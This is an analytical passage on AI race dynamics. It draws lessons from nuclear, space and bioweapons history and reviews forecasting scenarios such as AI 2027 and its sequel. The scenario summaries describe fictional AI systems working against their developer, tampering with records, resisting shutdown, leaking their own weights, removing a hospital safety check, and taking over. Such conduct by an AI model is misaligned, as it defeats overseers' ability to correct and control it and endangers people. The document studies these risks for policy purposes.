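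Later evidence supports only part of this. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway reports that Soviet scientists got nothing useful from the fallout. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. An essay in The New York Review of Books likewise attributes the thermonuclear age to two national decisions. A mutual halt was therefore unlikely. But York's main claim, that the United States would have been safe even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead, doesn't depend on Stalin's goodwill.

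The Soviet test explains the decision on the Super better than it explains the wider American build-up. A month before the test, Truman was already asking for advice on a "sharp acceleration" of bomb production that would need at least $300 million of new plant (*President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*). A $1.4 billion expansion followed in October 1950, after the Korean War had begun.

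### What the race did to nuclear safety

The Soviet test also led American officials to set aside safety rules at Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington state. By 1949 Hanford had cut its daily emissions of radioactive iodine to a thousandth of their wartime peak. But the Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants, and its instruments could not pick up Hanford's cleaner exhaust from more than two miles away. In October officials agreed to make the exhaust dirtier for one experiment, later called the Green Run.

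On 3 December, workers at Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the pollution scrubbers off. ACHRE, a federal committee that investigated past radiation experiments during the 1990s, estimates that this released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131. Radioactivity on nearby plants reached up to 400 times the long-term safety limit for livestock. ACHRE judged that the effects on public health were quite limited, but this was partly luck, because the planners didn't know that people would take in most of the iodine through milk. Hanford's manager wrote afterwards that his safety staff would resist a repeat. The Soviet entry led to one serious breach at Hanford, but routine practice there doesn't seem to have become laxer.

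In the Bravo test on 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Public anger helped bring about a test moratorium in 1958 and the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

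New entrants tested nuclear weapons during both agreements. France tested its first bomb in 1960, during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union cited the French tests among its reasons for resuming its own in 1961, though the Berlin crisis and a backlog of new designs were probably more important. China stayed outside the 1963 treaty and tested in the atmosphere from 1964 to 1980, as France did until 1974. Yet none of the three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, used its right to withdraw. The treaty did little to hold them back, because they could go on developing weapons with underground tests. States can therefore keep following a safety norm when an entrant ignores it, at least if following it doesn't slow them down much. A norm of testing AI systems for months before release would be harder to maintain, because it delays developers more.

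### China, India and the rules for the next entrant

China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. The American government had expected this. In late 1963, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that 95 per cent of his country's interest in a non-proliferation agreement was due to China, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

After the test, President Johnson asked the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation what to do. In January 1965 it warned that India and Japan might soon decide to build bombs, and that Pakistan, Israel and Egypt could follow. It recommended a treaty open to as many countries as possible, pressure on particular governments, and an agreement among suppliers to sell nuclear materials only under safeguards. It also doubted that other countries would forgo nuclear weapons forever if the two superpowers continued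 their arms race. Rusk had "real doubts" about these recommendations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the administration kept the report private for the time being.

The United States had been fairly relaxed about British and French bombs, and had planned to share control of some nuclear weapons with its allies. Miller (2015), in the working paper *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, argues that China's test changed this by raising fears that bombs would spread from country to country. China was poor, so its success made a bomb look feasible for many other countries, and no other country in its region had nuclear weapons. Other political scientists think the superpowers mainly wanted to keep their allies dependent, or to stop West Germany and India. Miller's explanation fits the timing better, although Rusk's remark shows that China was already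 influencing policy before the test. If Miller is right, an entrant with modest means can alarm incumbents more than a rich one because it shows how many others could follow. DeepSeek may have had a similar effect in AI.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967. It therefore accepted China's entry but was meant to prevent further ones. China's entry also led the United States to start a new weapons programme, Sentinel, a missile defence system announced in September 1967 and intended mainly to defend against a Chinese attack.

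India, which never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb underground in May 1974 and called the test a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The established nuclear powers hardly changed their own programmes in response, while Pakistan sped up the programme it had begun two years earlier. The main suppliers of nuclear technology, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common export rules in 1978.

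In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and export rules on nuclear technology probably deserve some of the credit, but countries with little interest in a bomb also had the least reason to stay out of the treaty, so some members may have gone without nuclear weapons anyway.

| Country | Position on the treaty | What happened |
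|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Joined in 1970 | Gave up its weapons research |
| South Korea | Joined in 1975 | Dropped a secret effort under American pressure |
| Iraq | Joined in 1969 | Ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tested in 1998 |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Tested in 2006 |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining |

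South Korea is the best evidence that outside pressure can stop an entrant that wants a nuclear bomb. It depended on the United States for its defence, and France cancelled the sale of a plant that would have let it extract plutonium. Pakistan shows the limits of export rules. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms because the rules covered complete equipment better than components. Supplier countries tightened those rules in 1992, after inspectors saw what Iraq had bought. In 2008 they exempted India, whose nuclear test had prompted the rules, so an entrant that holds out for long enough may be accepted.

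### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On 27 January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. President Kennedy had set NASA the goal of landing people on the Moon by the end of the decade in 1961, shortly after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. The official inquiry, the *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* (1967), gives an electrical arc as the most likely cause of the fire but does not establish exactly what started it. It also lists the conditions that made the fire deadly. The sealed cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, along with a lot of flammable material and vulnerable wiring. The crew needed at least 90 seconds to open the hatch, and nobody had classified the test as hazardous.

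The Apollo 1 review board found poor design, workmanship and quality control, and 113 significant engineering changes were still outstanding when the manufacturer delivered the spacecraft. These problems suggest haste, but the board did not blame the race with the Soviet Union, and some of the causes had little to do with it. NASA had chosen pure oxygen years earlier because it made the spacecraft lighter and simpler. Every earlier American crew had flown with it safely, which made it easy to underestimate the danger. Rivalry therefore partly explains the accident, mainly through the deadline.

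Pressure to catch up with the United States helps explain what happened to Soyuz 1 in April 1967. The Soviet Union hadn't flown a crew since March 1965, and the United States had flown ten in that time. According to Asif Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Soviet engineers had tried to launch three Soyuz spacecraft without crews before Soyuz 1. One couldn't hold its position in orbit, another never left the launch pad because its rocket exploded, and the third came down with a hole burned in its heat shield. Soyuz 1 carried Vladimir Komarov, and a second crew was due to join him in orbit the next day. A solar panel failed to open soon after launch, so managers cancelled the second flight. On 24 April Komarov's parachutes failed and he died in the crash. The second spacecraft probably had the same fault, so the cancellation may have saved its crew.

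Political leaders wanted a success, but the engineers also believed they had fixed the earlier faults. The three failed attempts are evidence of political pressure, because it is hard to see why a programme under no pressure would have flown a person on the fourth. A popular story that Yuri Gagarin and his colleagues listed 203 defects in a memo that officials suppressed is weaker evidence. It rests largely on one former KGB officer's recollections, and Siddiqi doubts it.

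Both countries stopped flying crews for about a year and a half. NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed flammable materials, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. It still reached the Moon first, in July 1969. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on the day of the Apollo fire, but it deals with weapons, territory and liability, and neither accident led to shared safety standards for spacecraft.

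In 1961 the trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. The Soviet Union concealed the accident until 1986, so NASA couldn't learn from it. NASA might not have learned much anyway, since it didn't change course after American test chambers caught fire in 1962.

Space agencies can also feel schedule pressure when they aren't racing a rival. NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* and its crew of seven in 2003, when Russia was its partner in building a space station. Investigators found that a deadline for the station had influenced decisions about the shuttle's safety.

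### A treaty broken in secret

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development, production and stockpiling, opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign. It already had a biological weapons programme and soon greatly expanded it. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

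The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme even though the United States had ended its own. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how leading scientists persuaded the government that genetics could produce new weapons, partly to get money for a neglected science. Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped, and American intelligence may have encouraged that doubt by feeding them false information about a continuing programme. So a state may race against a competitor that has already stopped, and the competitor's assurances may not be enough to end the race.

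In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, says in *Biohazard* (1999) that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it, though he heard this from others. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, found the official account plausible in the 1980s, but later led a team that investigated in the city itself. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues identified at least 66 deaths and showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They estimated that the release could have weighed less than a gram.

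The secrecy around the Sverdlovsk anthrax accident probably made it deadlier, because doctors at first didn't know what they were treating. The Soviet programme continued and, according to Alibek, moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a breach in 1980 but did not restart its own offensive programme. It learned how large the Soviet programme was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the truth about Sverdlovsk in 1992.

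The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and an attempt to add them failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. The norm against these weapons held among the countries that followed it partly because they didn't know how badly the Soviet Union had broken it. If they had known in 1975, they might have restarted their own weapons programs or pressed harder for inspections.

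### Counting plutonium and copying software

Nuclear inspectors rely on arithmetic that doesn't work for software. They take the amount of material at the start of a period (*B*), add what arrived (*R*), subtract what left (*S*), and compare the result with what they find at the end (*E*). The material unaccounted for is

*B* + *R* − *S* − *E*.

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find only 510 kg, 10 kg is missing, which is more than the 8 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. But someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the same calculation would show nothing missing.

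Chips are more like plutonium, because few factories can make the best ones and an inspector could count them. But unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so a fixed limit on chips would allow more capable models every year. Biological weapons resemble AI more closely in some ways, because microbes, like AI models, can be copied, and the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. This is discouraging because the rules on biological weapons failed most badly.

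Another difference makes AI entrants easier to regulate. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and India, Pakistan and Israel never accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most AI entrants are companies, and a government can bind companies on its territory without their consent. It may also be able to do so faster. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear suppliers' published rules each came about three years and eight months after the test that prompted them. xAI and Meta both got near the frontier in less time than that, so a rule that took as long would have come too late to affect either. California enacted a frontier AI bill only a year after vetoing another. Binding a foreign state-backed programme, though, would still require slow negotiation.

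Some researchers reject the nuclear comparison. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that non-proliferation is the wrong aim because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse than rely on a few companies to restrict access to models. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, who study nuclear policy, reach a similar conclusion in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, also thinks nuclear weapons are a poor guide, and her book *AI Needs You* (2024) draws instead on the space race, IVF and the internet.

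The nuclear precedent is a weaker guide to rules for AI than to how rivals react, because a bomb has one purpose and AI has thousands. The Atomic Energy Commission noted in 1949 that the Super had no apparent peacetime use, so the country would have lost nothing commercially by giving it up. An AI company that gives up a model loses revenue, and its customers lose something useful. But a government that fears a competitor's unseen progress may behave in much the same way whether the competitor is enriching uranium or training a model.

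It is also easy to choose cases that support a conclusion already reached. Someone arguing that rivalry causes fatal accidents can cite Soyuz 1, while a sceptic can cite *Columbia*. The historian Ernest May complained in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that policymakers tend to seize on the first analogy that comes to mind. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), he and the political scientist Richard Neustadt suggest listing how a past case resembles and differs from the present one before drawing any lesson. That helps with known cases, but states can hide others for decades. The public didn't learn of the Green Run for 37 years or of Bondarenko's death for 25, and state programmes may well have had other accidents that no outsider has heard of yet.

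## How forecasting scenarios represent entry

No historical case covers an entrant that arrives while AI systems are doing most of the research on their own successors. Forecasters explore that possibility with role-playing games and with scenarios, which are detailed stories about how AI might develop. A scenario's writers have to decide who is competing, how far apart the competitors are, and what they do when safety work slows them down, though the scenario can't show that any of this will happen.

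### AI 2027: one leader and a Chinese state programme

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field. Other American companies are three to nine months behind, and the main Chinese developer is called DeepCent. The writers present the story as one of many possible futures. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

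OpenBrain would be very expensive to match. Its latest public model in late 2025 took 10^27 operations to train, fifty times as many as GPT-4, and the company is building data centres that could handle a training run of 10^28 operations. By late 2026 its working compute costs $200 billion to own and draws 6 of the 38 gigawatts that AI uses worldwide. Safe Superintelligence's reported $8 billion would buy 4 per cent of that compute.

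No new company reaches the frontier in AI 2027, but existing rivals affect what OpenBrain does. In early 2026, several competitors' models, including an open-weight one, catch up with OpenBrain's public model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing a better one. In July 2027, the trailing American companies release strong models and lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, which outside evaluators have had for only a week. Their early results suggest that a modified version could guide amateurs in making a biological weapon. To prevent such misuse, OpenBrain relies on keeping the weights secure and on the model's resistance to manipulation.

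China's effort counts as entry because the government restarts it on a larger scale. In the scenario, the state nationalises AI research from mid-2026 and gradually merges the best researchers into a group led by DeepCent. It also sends more than 80 per cent of new chips to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

| Date in the story | China's position | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months behind | 12% of the world's AI compute, almost half of it working for the DeepCent group |
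| February 2027 | Steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 | 40% of China's compute is at the Tianwan site |
| August 2027 | Two months behind | 10% of the world's, against 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies |
| November 2027, "race" ending | Three months behind | Not stated |

China's share of the world's compute falls slightly during this period, so theft probably does more than consolidation to close the gap. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails, though its spies get some algorithmic secrets. These aren't very useful because Russia has no notable AI project. In the story, as with published research and distillation, knowledge from the leaders mainly helps those who already have the staff and chips to use it.

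In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems make its algorithmic research ten times as fast as unaided human research in June 2027 and 25 times as fast in August. At those speeds, a two-month lead amounts to between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. A newcomer six months behind would have little chance of catching up through its own research unless it had similar AI systems.

### What the lead does to the decision

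In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to stop using Agent-4, while others object that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide, and the story splits into two endings.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the "slowdown" ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. China is equally close in both, so the size of the lead doesn't decide the vote by itself. Two of the ten members vote differently because of public pressure and their own fear of misaligned AI.

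The race ending of AI Futures Project's scenario also casts doubt on the idea that a larger lead makes a developer more careful. By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders, who earlier refused to slow down because China was too close, now ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Aschenbrenner expected a government-led project to give up some of its lead to work on safety, but the officials in this scenario prefer to keep all of theirs. Misaligned AI later kills almost everyone.

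In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down by replacing Agent-4, which could speed up AI research by a factor of 70, with a more transparent system that speeds it up by a factor of 20. DeepCent starts to close the gap. The American government responds by combining the country's leading AI projects, which gives OpenBrain more compute. The merger protects OpenBrain's lead over its foreign rival by eliminating its domestic competitors. The plan would be less secure if another well-funded American company appeared afterward, but none does.

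The AI Futures Project concludes from its story that an international race will lead developers to cut corners, and that theft makes this worse by shortening the lead. The story illustrates this but can't test it, because the writers chose how OpenBrain would react. They don't recommend either ending.

### A sequel with four close competitors

At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project noted that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead. Its sequel to *AI 2027*, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), therefore gives the fictional company OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind in early 2027. DeepCent, a Chinese company, is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain.

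The closer race makes everyone hurry at first. Some executives want more time to fix their models, but they are overruled by others who argue that the first products released will win the revenue and investment needed for more data centres. NeuroMorph's model then removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The company withdraws the model and raises safety's share of its compute from 4 to 9 per cent.

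Elaris tries to compete on reliability. Its rivals adopt a faster form of reasoning that people can't easily read, while Elaris keeps its models' reasoning in ordinary text. This slows Elaris so much that it falls further behind, and after a few months it gives up this safeguard and switches too, using NeuroMorph's research to reduce the danger. In October, Elaris and NeuroMorph merge because they are worried about OpenBrain's practices.

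A second strong developer also helps. The government has Elaris's model examine Agent-4 for misalignment, and has Agent-4 examine Elaris's model. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but the president can order Agent-4 shut down without leaving the country with no advanced system. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain has only its own older and weaker models to fall back on.

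Comparing the two stories doesn't isolate the effect of having three leaders rather than one. In the sequel, Agent-4 also resists shutdown, alignment is slightly easier and the American government has somewhat better judgement. Any of these changes could explain why events turn out differently.

### The 2026 example with three companies

The 18-month and 75 per cent figures that Gan used come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. Both apply to development at full speed, and the 75 per cent is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum. The Project supposes that this would reduce the chance of takeover to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

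The Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example", and Gan calls them judgements. With three frontier companies, the Project works out an average allowance of roughly 1 per cent risk per company per month. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If the risk is the same in each, a total of 40 per cent allows

1 − 0.6^(1/54),

or about 0.94 per cent per company-month.

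The example does not include an entrant. If a fourth company joined at the start under the same limit, there would be 72 company-months and the total risk would rise to 49 per cent. To keep the total risk at 40 per cent, the government would have to lower every company's limit to about 0.7 per cent. The incumbents would probably object to having to become safer to make room for the newcomer. The limit would also have to fall if the regime lengthened the dangerous period. With three companies and an extra year, it would be about 0.57 per cent.

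Some of the Project's other proposals would affect entrants very differently from incumbents. One would make frontier companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. A neolab with no product has no customers to serve, so it would have to leave most of its chips idle, rent them out or launch a product. Another proposal would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would reduce a leader's advantage over an entrant, because the leader could no longer use its newest model to help build the next one.

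China is the most serious outsider in the proposals. The Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling their models and using their algorithms. A slowdown could therefore last about a year before the United States had to speed up again. The proposals include no estimate of how long a slowdown could last if an entrant with its own methods appeared.

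*AI 2040: Plan A*, the Project's other successor to *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which the major powers agree on a slowdown. The agreement requires developers to publish all their AI research, which makes cheating easier to detect but would also give an outsider their methods. The Project recognises a related danger from "dark compute", meaning chips that nobody in the agreement is monitoring, which a late entrant would need in large numbers.

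### A European company catches up

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats the number of leading developers as uncertain. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several actors control advanced AI.

A European developer catches up in the "Plateau" scenario. Several European countries announce AI projects worth billions of euros, often with private money from the Middle East, while American companies run short of good training data and investors. One unnamed EU country pulls ahead, and before the end of 2025 its best company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders. This is the clearest case in these scenarios of a middle power reaching the frontier, but it happens because progress at the frontier has nearly stopped, so it is of little use for judging how a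 European entrant would affect a fast race. The company also has no particular influence over safety decisions in the story.

A different latecomer matters more in one of Plateau's endings. In 2027 a company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in AI agents, and rivals hire away some of its researchers. Four months later OmniAI, an American open-weight developer, has a model almost as good. OmniAI releases the weights, but withholds some of the software and adds protections against harmful modification. By December a group of researchers has broken the protections, and criminals are soon using unrestricted copies. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China ban open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

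OmniAI causes damage because it combines a four-month lag with a release that nobody can reverse, not because it is reckless. It is unusually careful by its own past standards. European governments have been reluctant to restrict open weights because few of them have strong AI companies of their own and their public services depend on free models. A country without a successful entrant may therefore prefer looser rules for entrants from other countries.

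In another scenario, "Big AI", deepfake crises push the United States towards restricting open models, investors demand closed systems, and a few companies take control of the market. Here a safety measure helps to shut out newcomers. The scenarios built from the Centre's two variables therefore include both an entrant whose releases spread danger and a market that nobody new can enter.

### What players do in a game

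*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams act for governments and AI companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games run over four years. Races between the teams often destabilised the game. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements but found them hard to keep robust. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the outcome. Good outcomes usually depended on cooperation between teams that had reasons to compete.

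A game like this can show that a sequence of decisions makes sense to the people making them, and players sometimes find a move that a lone writer would miss. But players know that nobody will die if they cut corners, and the designers decide in advance what each team can do and how dangerous those actions are. The lessons come from the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled experiment. The facilitators were unpaid for roughly half the games and earned a fixed rate for the rest, so money is probably a smaller source of bias than their interest in showing that AI races are dangerous.

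The exercises don't isolate the effect of a newcomer. Organisers could measure it by adding a team halfway through some games, but they would need many games to get a reliable result. If a late entrant doubled the share of games ending in catastrophe from 30 to 60 per cent, a standard statistical test comparing 20 games with a late entrant and 20 without would detect the difference only about half the time.

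Games and written scenarios aren't independent evidence. The AI Futures Project used about 25 tabletop exercises in preparing *AI 2027*. If players in those exercises expected a race because they had read about one, the scenario would partly repeat those expectations.

### AI 2027 compared with events to late 2026

In February 2026, the Project graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The grading included little about competitors and came before the months when China consolidates its effort in the scenario, so the comparison below is not the Project's.

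| Subject | *AI 2027* | Events to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders | OpenBrain, with others 3–9 months behind | OpenAI and Anthropic near the front together; developers usually within a few months of each other |
| China's lag in mid-2026 | About six months | Estimates from four to twelve months, depending on the test and the estimator |
| China's organisation | Nationalisation and a single group | Several competing companies, with state money and direction |
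| New American challengers | None | Meta's restart, and dozens of neolabs |
| Restraint by leaders | Keep the best model in-house but go on using it | OpenAI paused some training; Anthropic delayed some |

The scenario predicted more than a year in advance that China would be six months behind the frontier. That was a good guess, though estimates of the gap vary so much that many guesses would have looked reasonable. The scenario was less accurate about how China would stay that close. It described Chinese developers consolidating their work, but DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba still run separate programmes. A secret consolidation is possible, but there is no public sign of one on the scale the scenario describes. The scenario dates the theft of Agent-2 to February 2027, so it is too early to count that prediction as wrong.

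The scenario's depiction of one clear American leader has proved the least accurate, and the Project changed it in the sequel. The error matters for safety because OpenBrain's committee worries almost entirely about China, while a real company that slowed down in 2026 had to worry at least as much about American rivals within a few weeks or months of it. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their work, at a point when the fictional company was still accelerating. OpenAI acted after its own agents had attacked another company, and nothing comparable happens to OpenBrain by that stage.

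In the scenario, trailing companies ask for rules to slow the leader. In reality, leaders such as Amodei and Altman have also called for limits, though they may have several motives. A scenario in which only trailing companies want regulation would give readers a poor idea of who might support it.

### Who is missing from the stories

Meta began its restart two months after *AI 2027* appeared and was close to the frontier ten months later. The scenario has no entrant of this kind, although nobody could expect it to predict Meta in particular. In the scenario's July 2027, investors put billions into start-ups that build products on other companies' models, whereas many real investors have been funding neolabs that hope to replace those models.

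Middle powers are mostly bystanders in *AI 2027*. America's allies don't know what OpenBrain has built, and when they find out, European leaders hold summits demanding a pause. The sequel gives other countries a larger part. Agent-4 leaks its own weights and offers its help to dozens of governments, which could then run a frontier system without having developed one and would suddenly need rules for operating it.

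Keeping the set of companies fixed makes a scenario easier to follow, and it is reasonable if AI progresses quickly. *AI 2027* takes only nine months to go from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, less time than Meta's restart took. A company that started after the coder appeared would probably be too late. But the speed is very uncertain. Gan reports that the Project's published forecasts for the similar stretch in the 2026 example have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. xAI, DeepSeek and Meta could each have completed their entire effort to reach the frontier within 3.6 years.

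Later starting dates also give new companies more time to enter. As of August 2026, the Project's team members' median estimates for fully automated coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. If the later dates are right, the companies that matter most at the end of the scenario may not exist yet.

### Treating entry as a variable

A scenario could include late entry by specifying how likely it is, how long the entrant takes to reach the frontier, and what standards it follows. These assumptions could then change the story at the points where somebody makes a safety decision.

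The chance of entry is the hardest to estimate. If each of 30 neolabs had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the frontier during the period, and their chances were independent, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But their chances aren't independent, because many neolabs are betting on new methods in the belief that current ones are close to a dead end. Several might succeed together if that is right, and perhaps none will if it is wrong. A scenario writer could represent this with one branch where the new methods work and one where they don't.

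For the delay, the earlier cases suggest about 10 months for a rich company rebuilding an existing effort, 18 for a group with chips and engineers, and 28 for a company starting from nothing. Standards need two numbers. One is the entrant's own monthly risk, as a multiple *m* of an incumbent's. The other is how its arrival changes the incumbents' risk, which becomes *r* times what it was. If the entrant arrives with *L* months left, it changes the total exposure in the three-company example from 54 company-months to

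*M* = 54 + *L*(*m* + 3(*r* − 1)).

The total risk is then 1 − 0.6^(*M*/54), which gives 40 per cent without an entrant.

| Entrant | Arrives after 4 months | After 10 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as the incumbents, which don't react (*m* = 1, *r* = 1) | 47% | 44% | 40% |
| Three times as dangerous, and incumbents become a fifth more dangerous (*m* = 3, *r* = 1.2) | 63% | 54% | 40% |
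| Half as dangerous, and incumbents become a fifth safer (*m* = 0.5, *r* = 0.8) | 39% | 40% | 40% |

The values of *m* and *r* are invented, but the formula shows that a careful entrant lowers the total only if it makes each of the three incumbents safer by more than a fraction *m*/3. An entrant half as dangerous as an incumbent, for example, has to make each incumbent a sixth safer to offset the danger it adds. That is why the careful entrant in the table helps so little, while the careless one does a lot of harm. The condition is easier to meet with more incumbents, because the entrant has more companies to influence.

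These figures spread the risk evenly over the 18 months. The AI Futures Project expects the later stages to be more dangerous. If so, an entrant that arrived after 10 months would matter more than the table shows. The calculation also keeps the period at 18 months, although a close rival might make everyone finish sooner.

A story could then include factors the formula omits. Suppose a neolab with a new method reached the frontier in October 2027, just before OpenBrain's committee voted. If the neolab had tested its system thoroughly and would let the government inspect it, members might feel safer about shutting Agent-4 down, as the president does in the sequel. If the neolab had published nothing and was close to overtaking OpenBrain, two of the six members who vote to slow down might change their minds.
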